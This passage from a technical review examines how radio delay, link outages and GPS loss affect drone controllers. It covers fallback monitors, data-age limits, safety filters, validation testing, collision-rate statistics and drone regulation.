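In *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions*, Sahu and Kumar (2026) measured the age of data received over a radio link. A 14 kg carrier drone releases a 1.8 kg child drone, which flies a short mission and then lands on the hovering carrier. No part of the system is learned, but a learned controller that shares positions by radio would face the same delays.

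The carrier sends its position and velocity with a timestamp. The child estimates the carrier's current position by assuming that its velocity hasn't changed since the last report, as the fast quadrotors do in Krátký and colleagues' simulations. If the reports are accurate, the error is at most ½*at*², where *a* is the carrier's greatest acceleration and *t* is the age of the data. The carrier's software limits its horizontal acceleration to 2 m/s², so the error is at most 1.7 cm for data 131 ms old. After 0.63 s the error could reach 40 cm, the full radius within which the child may begin its final descent, and after 2 s it could reach 4 m. Once the data pass a fixed age, the child is therefore programmed to stop using the estimate, break off the landing and wait at a safe distance.

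Sahu and Kumar ran 20 outdoor trials in light wind, and 17 completed the mission. Both drones used RTK, the corrected form of GPS, and never lost their centimetre-level position fix. In the successful landings, the carrier data were between 71 and 131 ms old.

The three failures occurred at different stages:

- The child drifted sideways during release, touched the edge of the platform and became tangled in a retaining rope.
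- The carrier moved up and down too much to release the child at all.
- The child approached the carrier but retreated before it had stayed within the 40 cm radius for the required 0.35 s.

Only the third failure happened during the landing, so 17 of the 18 attempted landings succeeded. The child would also have retreated if it had broken off because of old data, but Sahu and Kumar found too little evidence to name a cause. No trial was recorded as an abort due to old data, so the flights provide no clear test of the rule for such aborts. Sahu and Kumar recommend logging the age of the data in future trials.

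Landings with older data were less accurate. The alignment error was smallest, at 13 cm, with the freshest data (71 ms old) and largest, at 24 cm, with the oldest (131 ms). Across all 17 landings, the correlation between data age and error is 0.93. The delay alone can hardly explain this, though, because under the formula the error grows by at most about 1.2 cm between those two ages. Some other factor, such as stronger carrier movement that also disturbed the radio link, may have increased both the data age and the error.

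The child always had a fresh measurement of its own position, so a late report could shift its target but could not cause the growing swings that occur in a delayed control loop. Sahu and Kumar tested harsher links only in simulation, with 3% message loss and delays of 40 to 120 ms. Simulated landings took longer and were less accurate without the position estimate, but Sahu and Kumar compared only one run per version and gave no figures.

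### A learned controller that commands by radio

A drone depends more on its link when the policy runs on another computer. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) flew a Crazyflie this way in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*. The policy transmits a desired thrust and rotation rate to the drone, with a control rate of 50 Hz. Only the innermost loop, which controls the rotation rate, runs on board. The drone estimates its position from inertial sensors, a downward camera and a distance sensor, without GPS or motion capture.

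The policy receives its last 32 observations at once, partly to compensate for sensor and transmission delays. These observations cover 0.64 s, and each contains 22 numbers, including the previous command. A second network uses past flight data to estimate outside forces, such as the weight of a payload.

Saj and colleagues tested the drone with added weights of up to 25% of its own mass. While hovering, it stayed within about 3 cm of its target on average, compared with 7 to 16 cm for a policy trained without disturbances. They did not fly a version with a shorter history, so the flights don't show how much the 32 observations helped. They also did not add any radio delay or measure the existing delay. The "delay" they report, between −0.14 and 0.10 s, is how far the drone was ahead of or behind a moving target.

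One comparison policy, trained with large random forces, oscillated so strongly that Saj and colleagues considered it unsafe to fly with heavier loads. They think it overreacted to sensor noise. An unmeasured radio delay could also have contributed, because fast corrections over a slow link cause the same kind of oscillation.

### The missing test over a cellular network

None of these four studies flew a drone over a cellular link with a learned controller running on a ground or edge computer, which would be the most direct test of the risk. The field measurements described earlier used real cellular links but no learned controllers. Saj and colleagues did test a learned controller, over a radio link whose delay is unknown.

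Those field measurements give some idea of how Saj and colleagues' controller would perform on a public 5G network. The average round trip of 98 ms in Türkiye corresponds to about five control steps, and the slowest 1% took at least 175 ms, or about nine steps. A history of 32 steps is long enough to cover both, but the policy would have to train with these delays to use it well.

Stability would be a bigger problem, because this controller corrects the drone's tilt over the link. If the commanded rotation rate is proportional to the tilt error, the delay limits from the hovering calculation also apply to tilt. At a gain of 10 per second, the longest stable delay is 0.16 s, and some messages in Türkiye took longer than that. In a two-second outage, a drone that kept repeating a rotation command of 30° per second would rotate another 60°. A policy that sends velocity commands, like the one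 Li and colleagues built, would be much safer to run remotely because the drone would control its own tilt.

### Why successful flights say little about rare collisions

| Study | Drone and controller | Speed | Flights | Position source | Delay or loss in flight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor, learned | 1.3 m/s average | Several, number not given | Not given | Obstacle data often over 100 ms old | None reported |
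| Wu and colleagues, indoors | 3 Crazyflies, learned with safety filter | 0.3 m/s | Not given | Motion capture | Not reported | None reported |
| Wu and colleagues, outdoors | 5 quadrotors, learned with safety filter | 8 m/s | Not given | GPS | Not reported | None reported |
| Sahu and Kumar | Carrier and child, hand-written | Carrier hovers; child's speed not given | 20 | RTK GPS | Carrier data 71–131 ms old in successful landings | 3 |
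| Saj and colleagues | Crazyflie, learned, run off the drone | Not given | Not given | Onboard sensors | Radio delay not measured | One comparison policy oscillated |

None of these studies reports a flight in which the drone lost GPS. A motion-capture room removes this risk because its cameras provide precise positions without satellite signals. Tests in such a room can show whether drones avoid each other when they know where they are, but not what happens when position data from a GPS receiver drift or arrive 300 ms late.

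Low speeds also make an outage less dangerous. In two seconds, a drone travels 0.6 m at 0.3 m/s, 2.6 m at 1.3 m/s and 16 m at 8 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a controller that stops the drone in time during slow flight in a small room may not do so during faster flight outdoors.

Only Sahu and Kumar list every trial, so the other studies give no success rate for their flights. Even 20 flights without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that the true collision rate is below 14%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 flights without a collision.

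As in simulation, short flights contain few outages. A 30 m flight at 1.3 m/s takes 23 s, so 20 such flights last less than eight minutes. With one outage every 100 s on average, as estimated earlier for a drone at 10 m/s on a commercial 5G network, they would include about five outages. If one outage in a hundred led to a collision, the chance of seeing one in those flights would be about 5%. Deliberately cutting the link once per flight would raise that chance only to about 18%.

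## Fallback control and safety validation before deployment

A drone flown by a learned controller needs a safe fallback controller and a rule for when to switch to it, however well the learned controller has been trained. Engineers then have to test how often the combined system fails. Little of the evidence below comes from drones with learned controllers. The age limits and test sizes are calculations, the research on safety filters is mostly theory and simulation, and the one large study of switching uses a simulated human pilot.

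### How old is too old

A monitor is a small program on the drone, separate from the neural network, that checks whether the network's inputs are still usable. The simplest kind checks whether the data is older than a set limit. Age must be counted from the moment of measurement, so each command from a ground station should include the timestamp of the observation it was based on.

The age limit follows from the stopping distance. Suppose the newest data put an obstacle at distance *c* ahead of a drone that flies at speed *v* and brakes at *b*. The drone covers *vA* while the data age by *A* seconds. It covers another *vs* during the switching time *s*, in which the fallback controller takes over and tilts the drone, and then *v*²/(2*b*) while braking. With a margin *m* for position errors, it stops in time if

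*vA* + *vs* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *m* ≤ *c*

Solving for *A* gives the age limit:

*A* ≤ (*c* − *m*)/*v* − *v*/(2*b*) − *s*

*Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) simulates a 1 kg quadrotor whose parameters give a realistic switching time *s*. The quadrotor has a control delay of 0.10 s and a further lag of 0.047 s, after which it can turn its thrust at about 3 radians per second. Braking at 5 m/s² requires a 27° tilt, which takes another 0.15 s, so *s* is about 0.3 s. If the drone is tilted 27° forwards when the monitor reacts, it has to turn twice as far, and *s* rises to almost 0.5 s.

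With *b* = 5 m/s², *m* = 2 m and *s* = 0.3 s, the age limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | At 10 m/s | At 5 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 4.8 s | 13.5 s |
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 2.8 s | 8.5 s |
| 15 m | 0 s | 1.8 s | 6.0 s |
| 5 m | Too fast | Too fast | 1.0 s |

"Too fast" means that the drone couldn't stop in time even with no delay in its data. A single fixed timeout can't suit a whole flight because the limit changes with the distance to obstacles. At 10 m/s, a one-second timeout is cautious 30 m from a wall but twice the limit at 20 m.

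The limit must also exceed the data ages that the link produces in normal use. In the earlier example with five fixes a second, the data are up to 0.4 s old, and one lost fix raises this to 0.6 s. At 10 m/s and 20 m from a wall, every lost fix would therefore trigger the fallback. The drone can avoid this by slowing down as it approaches the wall. To tolerate two lost fixes in a row (data 0.8 s old), it must fly no faster than 9 m/s at 20 m, 7.2 m/s at 15 m and 2.3 m/s at 5 m.

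The limit on data age is even shorter when the obstacle is a moving aircraft. When flying at 10 m/s toward a wall 60 m away, the drone could use data up to 4.5 s old. If the obstacle is instead another drone that approaches at 10 m/s and doesn't brake, the limit is 1.1 s.

The formula assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed while the data get older. If the network commands accelerations, a drone that repeats the last command may speed up, so the designer should use the highest speed the drone could reach. During a GPS outage, the margin *m* must grow with the position error. An extra 2 m of error lowers the limit by 0.2 s at 10 m/s.

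A monitor that checks only the age of its inputs will miss some bad ones. It should also check the state estimator's reported uncertainty and compare the GPS position with a second source of motion data to catch spoofed fixes, which arrive on time. It can look for combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, such as a frozen position with a high speed.

### Handing over to the fallback and back

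The fallback controller should run all the time, even while the learned controller is flying the drone. Many hand-written controllers slowly build up a correction for steady wind or a heavy payload. If that correction starts at zero, thrust or tilt can jump when the fallback takes over. A fallback that tracks the commands the drone is executing can start from the current thrust and tilt.

A fallback controller's first task is usually to brake, which needs much less information than navigation. Stopping from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 2 s. Even with the one-degree attitude error used in the theory section, dead reckoning drifts by only about 0.3 m in that time, so a drone can often stop safely without GPS. It then needs optical flow or another onboard sensor to stay in place. If it has none, it has to land.

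A drone needs a reliable position for the whole flight home, so the fallback should start a return only if the estimator still has a global position and an independent sensor confirms it. The sensor check matters because the GPS signals may be false. Retracing the outbound path is often safer than flying straight back, because the link and GPS worked there a short time ago. If twenty drones lose their connection to the same network cell and head for one landing site, their routes converge while the ground station can't separate them, so each drone needs its own return height or landing spot assigned before take-off.

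The drone does not have to return to the learned controller as soon as a message arrives, since a single message shows only that the link worked for a moment. The controller's list of pending commands must first be updated with those the fallback issued during the outage. If the controller is a recurrent network, its memory also still reflects the flight before the outage. Before the switch, the controller can compute commands without flying the drone while the monitor checks that they are reasonable. Switching back is safest when the drone is hovering.

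If the drone switches back to the network as soon as the age drops below the limit, it can alternate rapidly between controllers. If the network steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, either would miss the tree, but a drone that alternates between them may fly straight into it. The remedy is a stricter condition for switching back. With an age limit of 0.8 s, for example, the drone might return to the network only after the age has stayed below 0.5 s for three seconds. The lower threshold must still exceed the normal peak of 0.4 s, or the drone would never switch back. The drone should switch to the fallback without any such wait.

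### A pilot whose commands arrive late

Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, simulated an uncrewed aircraft that either a remote pilot or an onboard detect-and-avoid system could steer away from another aircraft. The pilot's commands arrived late, with round-trip latencies of 0.2 to 10 s. The onboard system could act at once, but Tabassum and Bai wanted to give the pilot as much control as was safe. Neither controller was learned, and the pilot was simulated with a statistical model of human responses.

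One study calculated in advance how long the aircraft could safely wait in each situation. It used a Markov decision process with two actions, waiting and evading, in which the intruder randomly changes its speed, heading or climb rate every second. Evading earns no reward. Waiting earns a small reward each second, but the reward becomes negative when the predicted miss distance is below 1,220 m and the height difference is below 122 m. The resulting "wait map" gives an age limit for each encounter. Wait times range from 1 to 40 s, and most are between 5 and 10 s. They are shorter when the aircraft approach head-on than when the intruder comes from behind, and they decrease as the aircraft get closer.

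While no pilot command is available, the aircraft keeps its course if the map allows at least 4 s of waiting and a separate forecast shows no loss of safe separation. Otherwise the onboard system takes over. When a late command arrives, the software checks whether it is still safe. If it isn't, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the pilot's chosen direction, then in the same plane (horizontal or vertical), and then in any direction. It found one in the chosen direction in 84% of these cases and in the same plane in the other 16%.

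Each version of the system flew 10,000 four-minute encounters. The table compares the two versions flown with varying latency, which averaged about 5 s.

| Result | No waiting | Wait map |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that gave control to the onboard system | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
| Onboard system overrode an available pilot command | 7,564 | 0 |
| Share of flight below safe separation | 0.016% | 0.019% |

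No simulation had a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within about 150 m horizontally and 37 m vertically. Waiting increased the time the aircraft spent too close to an intruder by 19%. Tabassum and Bai consider this increase minor because the breaches were brief and slight by the standard measure of severity.

The result supports a wait time that varies with the situation, but the numbers don't transfer to small drones. The aircraft flew at 55 m/s with margins of hundreds of metres, and the map divided the surrounding airspace into cells 250 m wide. The onboard system also had current information about the intruder throughout, which a drone would lack if it learned about other traffic only through the failed link.

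### Safety filters that allow for delay

A monitor replaces the learned controller altogether. A safety filter leaves it in charge and changes only the commands that would be dangerous. Many filters use a control barrier function *h*, which is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the edge of danger. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) starts from a common form of the rule, which the filter enforces at every step *k*:

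*h*(*k* + 1) ≥ (1 − *λ*) *h*(*k*)

*λ*, which is between zero and one, is the largest fraction of the margin that a single step may use up. With *λ* = 0.2, a margin of 10 m can shrink to 8 m, then to 6.4 m, but it never becomes negative.

Delay breaks this rule if the filter calculates *h* from an old position. For example, *h* could be the distance to a wall minus the braking distance. A drone at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If it is 12 m from the wall, the filter calculates a margin of 2 m. If the next command takes effect 0.2 s later, the drone will be 10 m from the wall by then and have no margin left.

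*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) proposes predicting the state the drone will be in when a command takes effect and applying the safety condition to that state. The ordinary condition works unchanged if the prediction is exact; otherwise, the filter needs an extra margin. The proof must also assume that the drone stays safe during the first delay interval, because commands already sent determine what happens then. Safety is therefore not guaranteed if the filter is switched on too close to a wall.

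*Control Barrier Functionals* (2022) covers systems whose motion depends on past states, such as a formation in which each drone reacts to its neighbours' old positions. The safety filter must then use a stretch of recent history instead of a single state, which makes the calculation much harder.

Delay can also make a safety filter unstable. *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) examines a road vehicle whose filter includes an estimate of outside forces. As the unmodelled delay increases, fewer settings keep the vehicle stable, and above a critical delay none of the analysed settings do. In simulation, carefully chosen settings kept the vehicle safe at shorter delays.

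*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) develops a "shield" for driving agents, which is a closer match for learned controllers. Software treats control as a game between the controller and its surroundings, and works out in advance every action after which the controller can always avoid an accident, whatever the surroundings do. When observations are delayed, an action must be safe in every state the world could be in by now, so longer delays leave fewer actions to choose from. For example, if a pedestrian can move one cell per step and the observation is three steps old, the shield must allow for a pedestrian anywhere within three cells.

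The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. When several replacements are safe, the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes ranking the states they lead to by distance from an unsafe state or by the longest delay at which each state still counts as safe. The second measure is a formal version of the age limit above. The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and covered pedestrians and other cars at junctions. The guarantee holds only if the model of the surroundings is right and the delay stays below the assumed maximum, so a long outage still requires a fallback.

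*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) shows that a safety filter can leave a drone almost no clearance from obstacles. Its simulated quadrotor flew at a fixed height around stationary obstacles, without delay, and its smallest clearances were between 0 and 1 mm. At 1 m/s, a delay of one millisecond would use up that margin. Tight acceleration limits can also leave no command that satisfies all the safety conditions. The designer has to decide in advance what the drone does in that case, and the usual choice is to brake as hard as possible.

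Real flights provide a little evidence. Sahu and Kumar used a barrier filter to control the vertical gap while their child drone descended onto its carrier. In the 17 completed missions, the smallest logged gap was 0.41 m, just above the 0.40 m at which the child sits on the carrier. They did not fly without the filter for comparison, so its contribution is unknown.

### A validation protocol

Standard benchmarks for learning under delay are still an open problem according to Alves Neto, so developers have to design their own tests. The order of the testing stages matters because each is slower and more expensive than the one before.

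The developer first declares the drone's operating limits, before testing. These might be speeds up to 8 m/s, data up to 0.8 s old, message loss up to 10%, link outages up to 3 s and GPS outages up to 10 s. The limits should come from the slowest measurements on the intended link. The developer also declares what the drone does when a limit is exceeded, because the tests have to cover this fallback too.

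Simulation sweeps then vary latency, loss and outage length one at a time to find where each begins to cause trouble. The steps have to be fine enough to catch narrow problems, such as an F-16 circling at 63 ms but not at 64. Combined sweeps follow, because a drone that copes with 0.3 s of latency and 2 s outages separately may still fail when both occur. Ten values of each disruption give 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 flights at 100 per combination, and the developer can add more wherever collisions or near misses appear. Every scenario should also run without disruption and with the fallback alone, to show whether the learned controller or the switching adds risk.

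Most randomly timed outages happen when nothing is near the drone. If a 60-second flight has a half-second window in which losing the link is dangerous, a single randomly timed outage begins in that window in fewer than 1% of flights. A simulator can save the state every tenth of a second and restart the flight from each of the 600 saved states, beginning the outage at that moment. The worst result reveals weaknesses that random timing would probably miss, but it doesn't measure how often collisions would happen.

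Some disruption patterns must be kept out of training and used only for testing. If the network was trained on the two-state loss model, the test should include recorded delays from another town, outages that affect GPS and the link at the same time, and gaps that repeat at regular intervals. A large drop in performance on these patterns suggests that the network has adapted to the particular delays in its simulator.

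The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real flight computer runs the real autopilot and network while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and moves a virtual drone. This can expose slow computation, mismatched clocks and wrong timeout settings that a pure simulation leaves out. Testers should send messages through the real radio where possible and measure the actual delays.

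Flight tests come last. The first flights can take place in an empty field with virtual obstacles, like the virtual hazards Wu and colleagues used. Testers can deliberately cut the link at moments that were dangerous in simulation. They then increase speed and outage length in steps. A separate radio lets the safety pilot control the drone without relying on the link being tested.

A useful report of the results includes:

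- collisions per flight hour, with the number of flights, hours and outages behind the figure
- the smallest separation in each flight, since an average over the flight hides near misses
- how long the drone takes to return to normal flight after reconnection, and how far it strays in that time
- how often the monitor switched too late or without need, and how often the drone changed controllers
- separate results for each disruption, with the version of the network and the disruption model

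### What a clean record proves

Suppose each test flight independently has a probability *p* of a collision. The chance of no collisions in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest collision probability that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is about

*p* = 3/*n*

This is how the 3,000 collision-free flights mentioned earlier support a limit of 1 collision in 1,000 flights. If one collision occurs, the test needs about 4,700 flights to support the same limit. The flights have to be independent, so 3,000 repetitions of the same route with the same outage provide much less evidence. Retraining the network produces a new controller, so the old test record does not directly apply to it.

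A limit of 1 in 1,000 is weaker than it sounds if every test flight contains one outage. On a link with an outage every 100 s, as estimated earlier for a commercial 5G network, a drone has 36 outages an hour. At one collision per 1,000 outages, it would collide about once every 28 flight hours. To show a rate below one collision per million hours, developers would need three million flight hours without a collision. A fleet of 100 drones flying ten hours a day would take about eight years to fly that many hours.

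The bound also holds only for the disruption model used in the test. If the simulated outages never exceed 3 s, even a million flights without a failure don't show whether the drone would fly safely through a 10 s outage.

A rate per flight hour is easy to get wrong. Tabassum and Bai divided the share of trajectory points at which the aircraft were too close by the 667 hours they had simulated. This gave about 3 in 10 million "per flight hour", which they classed as "remote" on a scale from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But a share of time divided by hours isn't a rate of events, and it falls if the simulation runs for longer. Even a single loss of separation in 667 hours is 1.5 per 1,000 hours, which is "frequent" on the same scale.

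Every simulation also contained an intruder, so those hours aren't ordinary flight hours, and it is fairer to count encounters. No near mid-air collisions in 10,000 encounters supports a probability below about 3 in 10,000 per encounter. If an aircraft meets such an intruder once every 100 flight hours, the rate is below 3 per million flight hours, provided that the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

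### Searching for rare failures

Rare-event methods find dangerous cases with fewer simulations. Importance sampling makes long outages more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 s. Only 0.7% of outages then last more than 10 s. If the simulator draws them with a mean of 10 s instead, 37% do. Each collision then counts with a weight equal to the real probability density of that outage length divided by the density used in the test. For a length of *t* seconds, this is

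weight = 5e^(−0.4*t*)

A collision in a 10 s outage counts as about 0.09 of a collision. Averaging the weighted counts over all the outages tested estimates the real probability of a collision per outage.

Splitting saves the moments when simulated drones nearly collide and continues each one many times with new random delays. Suppose 1% of flights come within 5 m of another drone, 5% of the continuations from there come within 2 m, and 2% of the continuations from that point end in a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000 flights. Running enough flights at each of the three stages takes far less time than waiting for such a collision in ordinary simulations.

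Developers can also let an optimisation algorithm choose the delays and reward it for causing a collision. This helps them find faults to fix, but they cannot estimate how often a failure found this way would occur unless they also know how likely its delays are.

All three methods focus on cases where the developer expects danger, so a search that favours long outages could miss a resonance at one particular short latency. Importance sampling can also give unstable estimates if a few collisions with large weights dominate the total. None of the methods corrects a wrong disruption model. If outages longer than 10 s are ten times as common as the model assumes, the estimated rate of collisions from those outages will be about ten times too low.

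### What aviation rules ask for

The FAA's proposed Part 108, the US rule most relevant to these drones, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. It was still not final in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quoted a senior Transportation Department official as saying in July that the published proposal was "very much what's coming".

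According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage where they fly, have procedures for lost communication, and report each loss of control or communication. They would also have to report every drone's flight hours, which are needed to calculate incident rates and are missing from the Baltic incident reports. Manufacturers would have to protect aircraft from deliberate electronic interference and test them against industry standards. The fact sheet lists no separate requirements for neural networks.

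*Clear Words, Safer Skies*, in the trade publication Autonomy Global, points out that the proposal doesn't define "adequate" coverage, and suggests link availability above 99% as an example. Even 99% availability would allow a single 36-second outage in an hour of flight. AVweb mentions a government audit that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance.

Under the proposal, staff would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of steering the drone themselves, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and industry groups objected to this. By default, PX4 hands control to a pilot with a stick when the offboard connection is lost. That would fit poorly with such a rule, so the drone would need an automatic fallback.

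In Europe, operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, for flights that carry more than a low risk. SORA rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and operators need stronger evidence of safety when the rating is higher. They have to show that their link suits the flight, that they have procedures for when the link or an outside service such as GPS degrades, and that the drone will stay within its approved area after a probable failure. These requirements concern the operation as a whole and don't cover how to test a neural network.

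The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses machine learning separately, in a 2024 concept paper that serves as non-binding guidance. The paper covers systems that assist or work with a human and leaves reinforcement learning for later. A controller trained by imitation is therefore closer to its scope than one trained by reinforcement learning, but a drone that flies without human involvement is outside that scope either way. These descriptions are based on the 2024 editions of SORA and the concept paper, so operators should confirm which edition is in force before applying.

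### Should a learned controller have the last word?

The argument for keeping learned controllers out of the safety-critical loop is that engineers can analyse a short hand-written braking routine line by line, and retraining the network doesn't change how the routine behaves. If the routine can always stop the drone in time, the learned controller has to be good enough to be useful, but not nearly perfect. Sahu and Kumar apply a similar principle to a system with no learned parts, in which mission software runs on a ground rover and each aircraft stabilises itself.

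If the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 flights and the fallback fails one time in 100, the drone crashes once in 100,000 flights, provided the fallback works as well during the controller's mistakes as at other times. It may not, because a jammer can both cause the mistake and remove the position data that the fallback needs.

One argument for giving the network more authority is that hand-written code isn't automatically safer. In the landing simulations by Aikins and colleagues, the learned controller with memory performed far better than the hand-written one when observations were missing. Stopping can also be the wrong response, such as halfway through a narrow gap or in the path of another aircraft. And a cautious monitor takes control most often near obstacles, where a skilled network may be most useful.

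The landing result is weak support for this because the hand-written controller had a fault that was probably easy to fix. The point about stopping is harder to rebut. A backup protects the drone only while a safe escape exists, so the monitor has to step in before the drone enters a gap where it can't stop. Once the drone is in the gap, the monitor must leave the network in control.

If the learned controller runs on the ground, there is a strong case for an independent onboard fallback, because even a well-trained network cannot send commands through a broken link. If the network runs on board and flies faster or closer to obstacles than the fallback can handle, it is part of the safety-critical loop, regardless of how the design documents classify it. Its developers then need direct evidence of its collision rate under delay. Gathering that evidence takes many flights, which is a good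 reason to limit such flying to places where a crash would hurt nobody.
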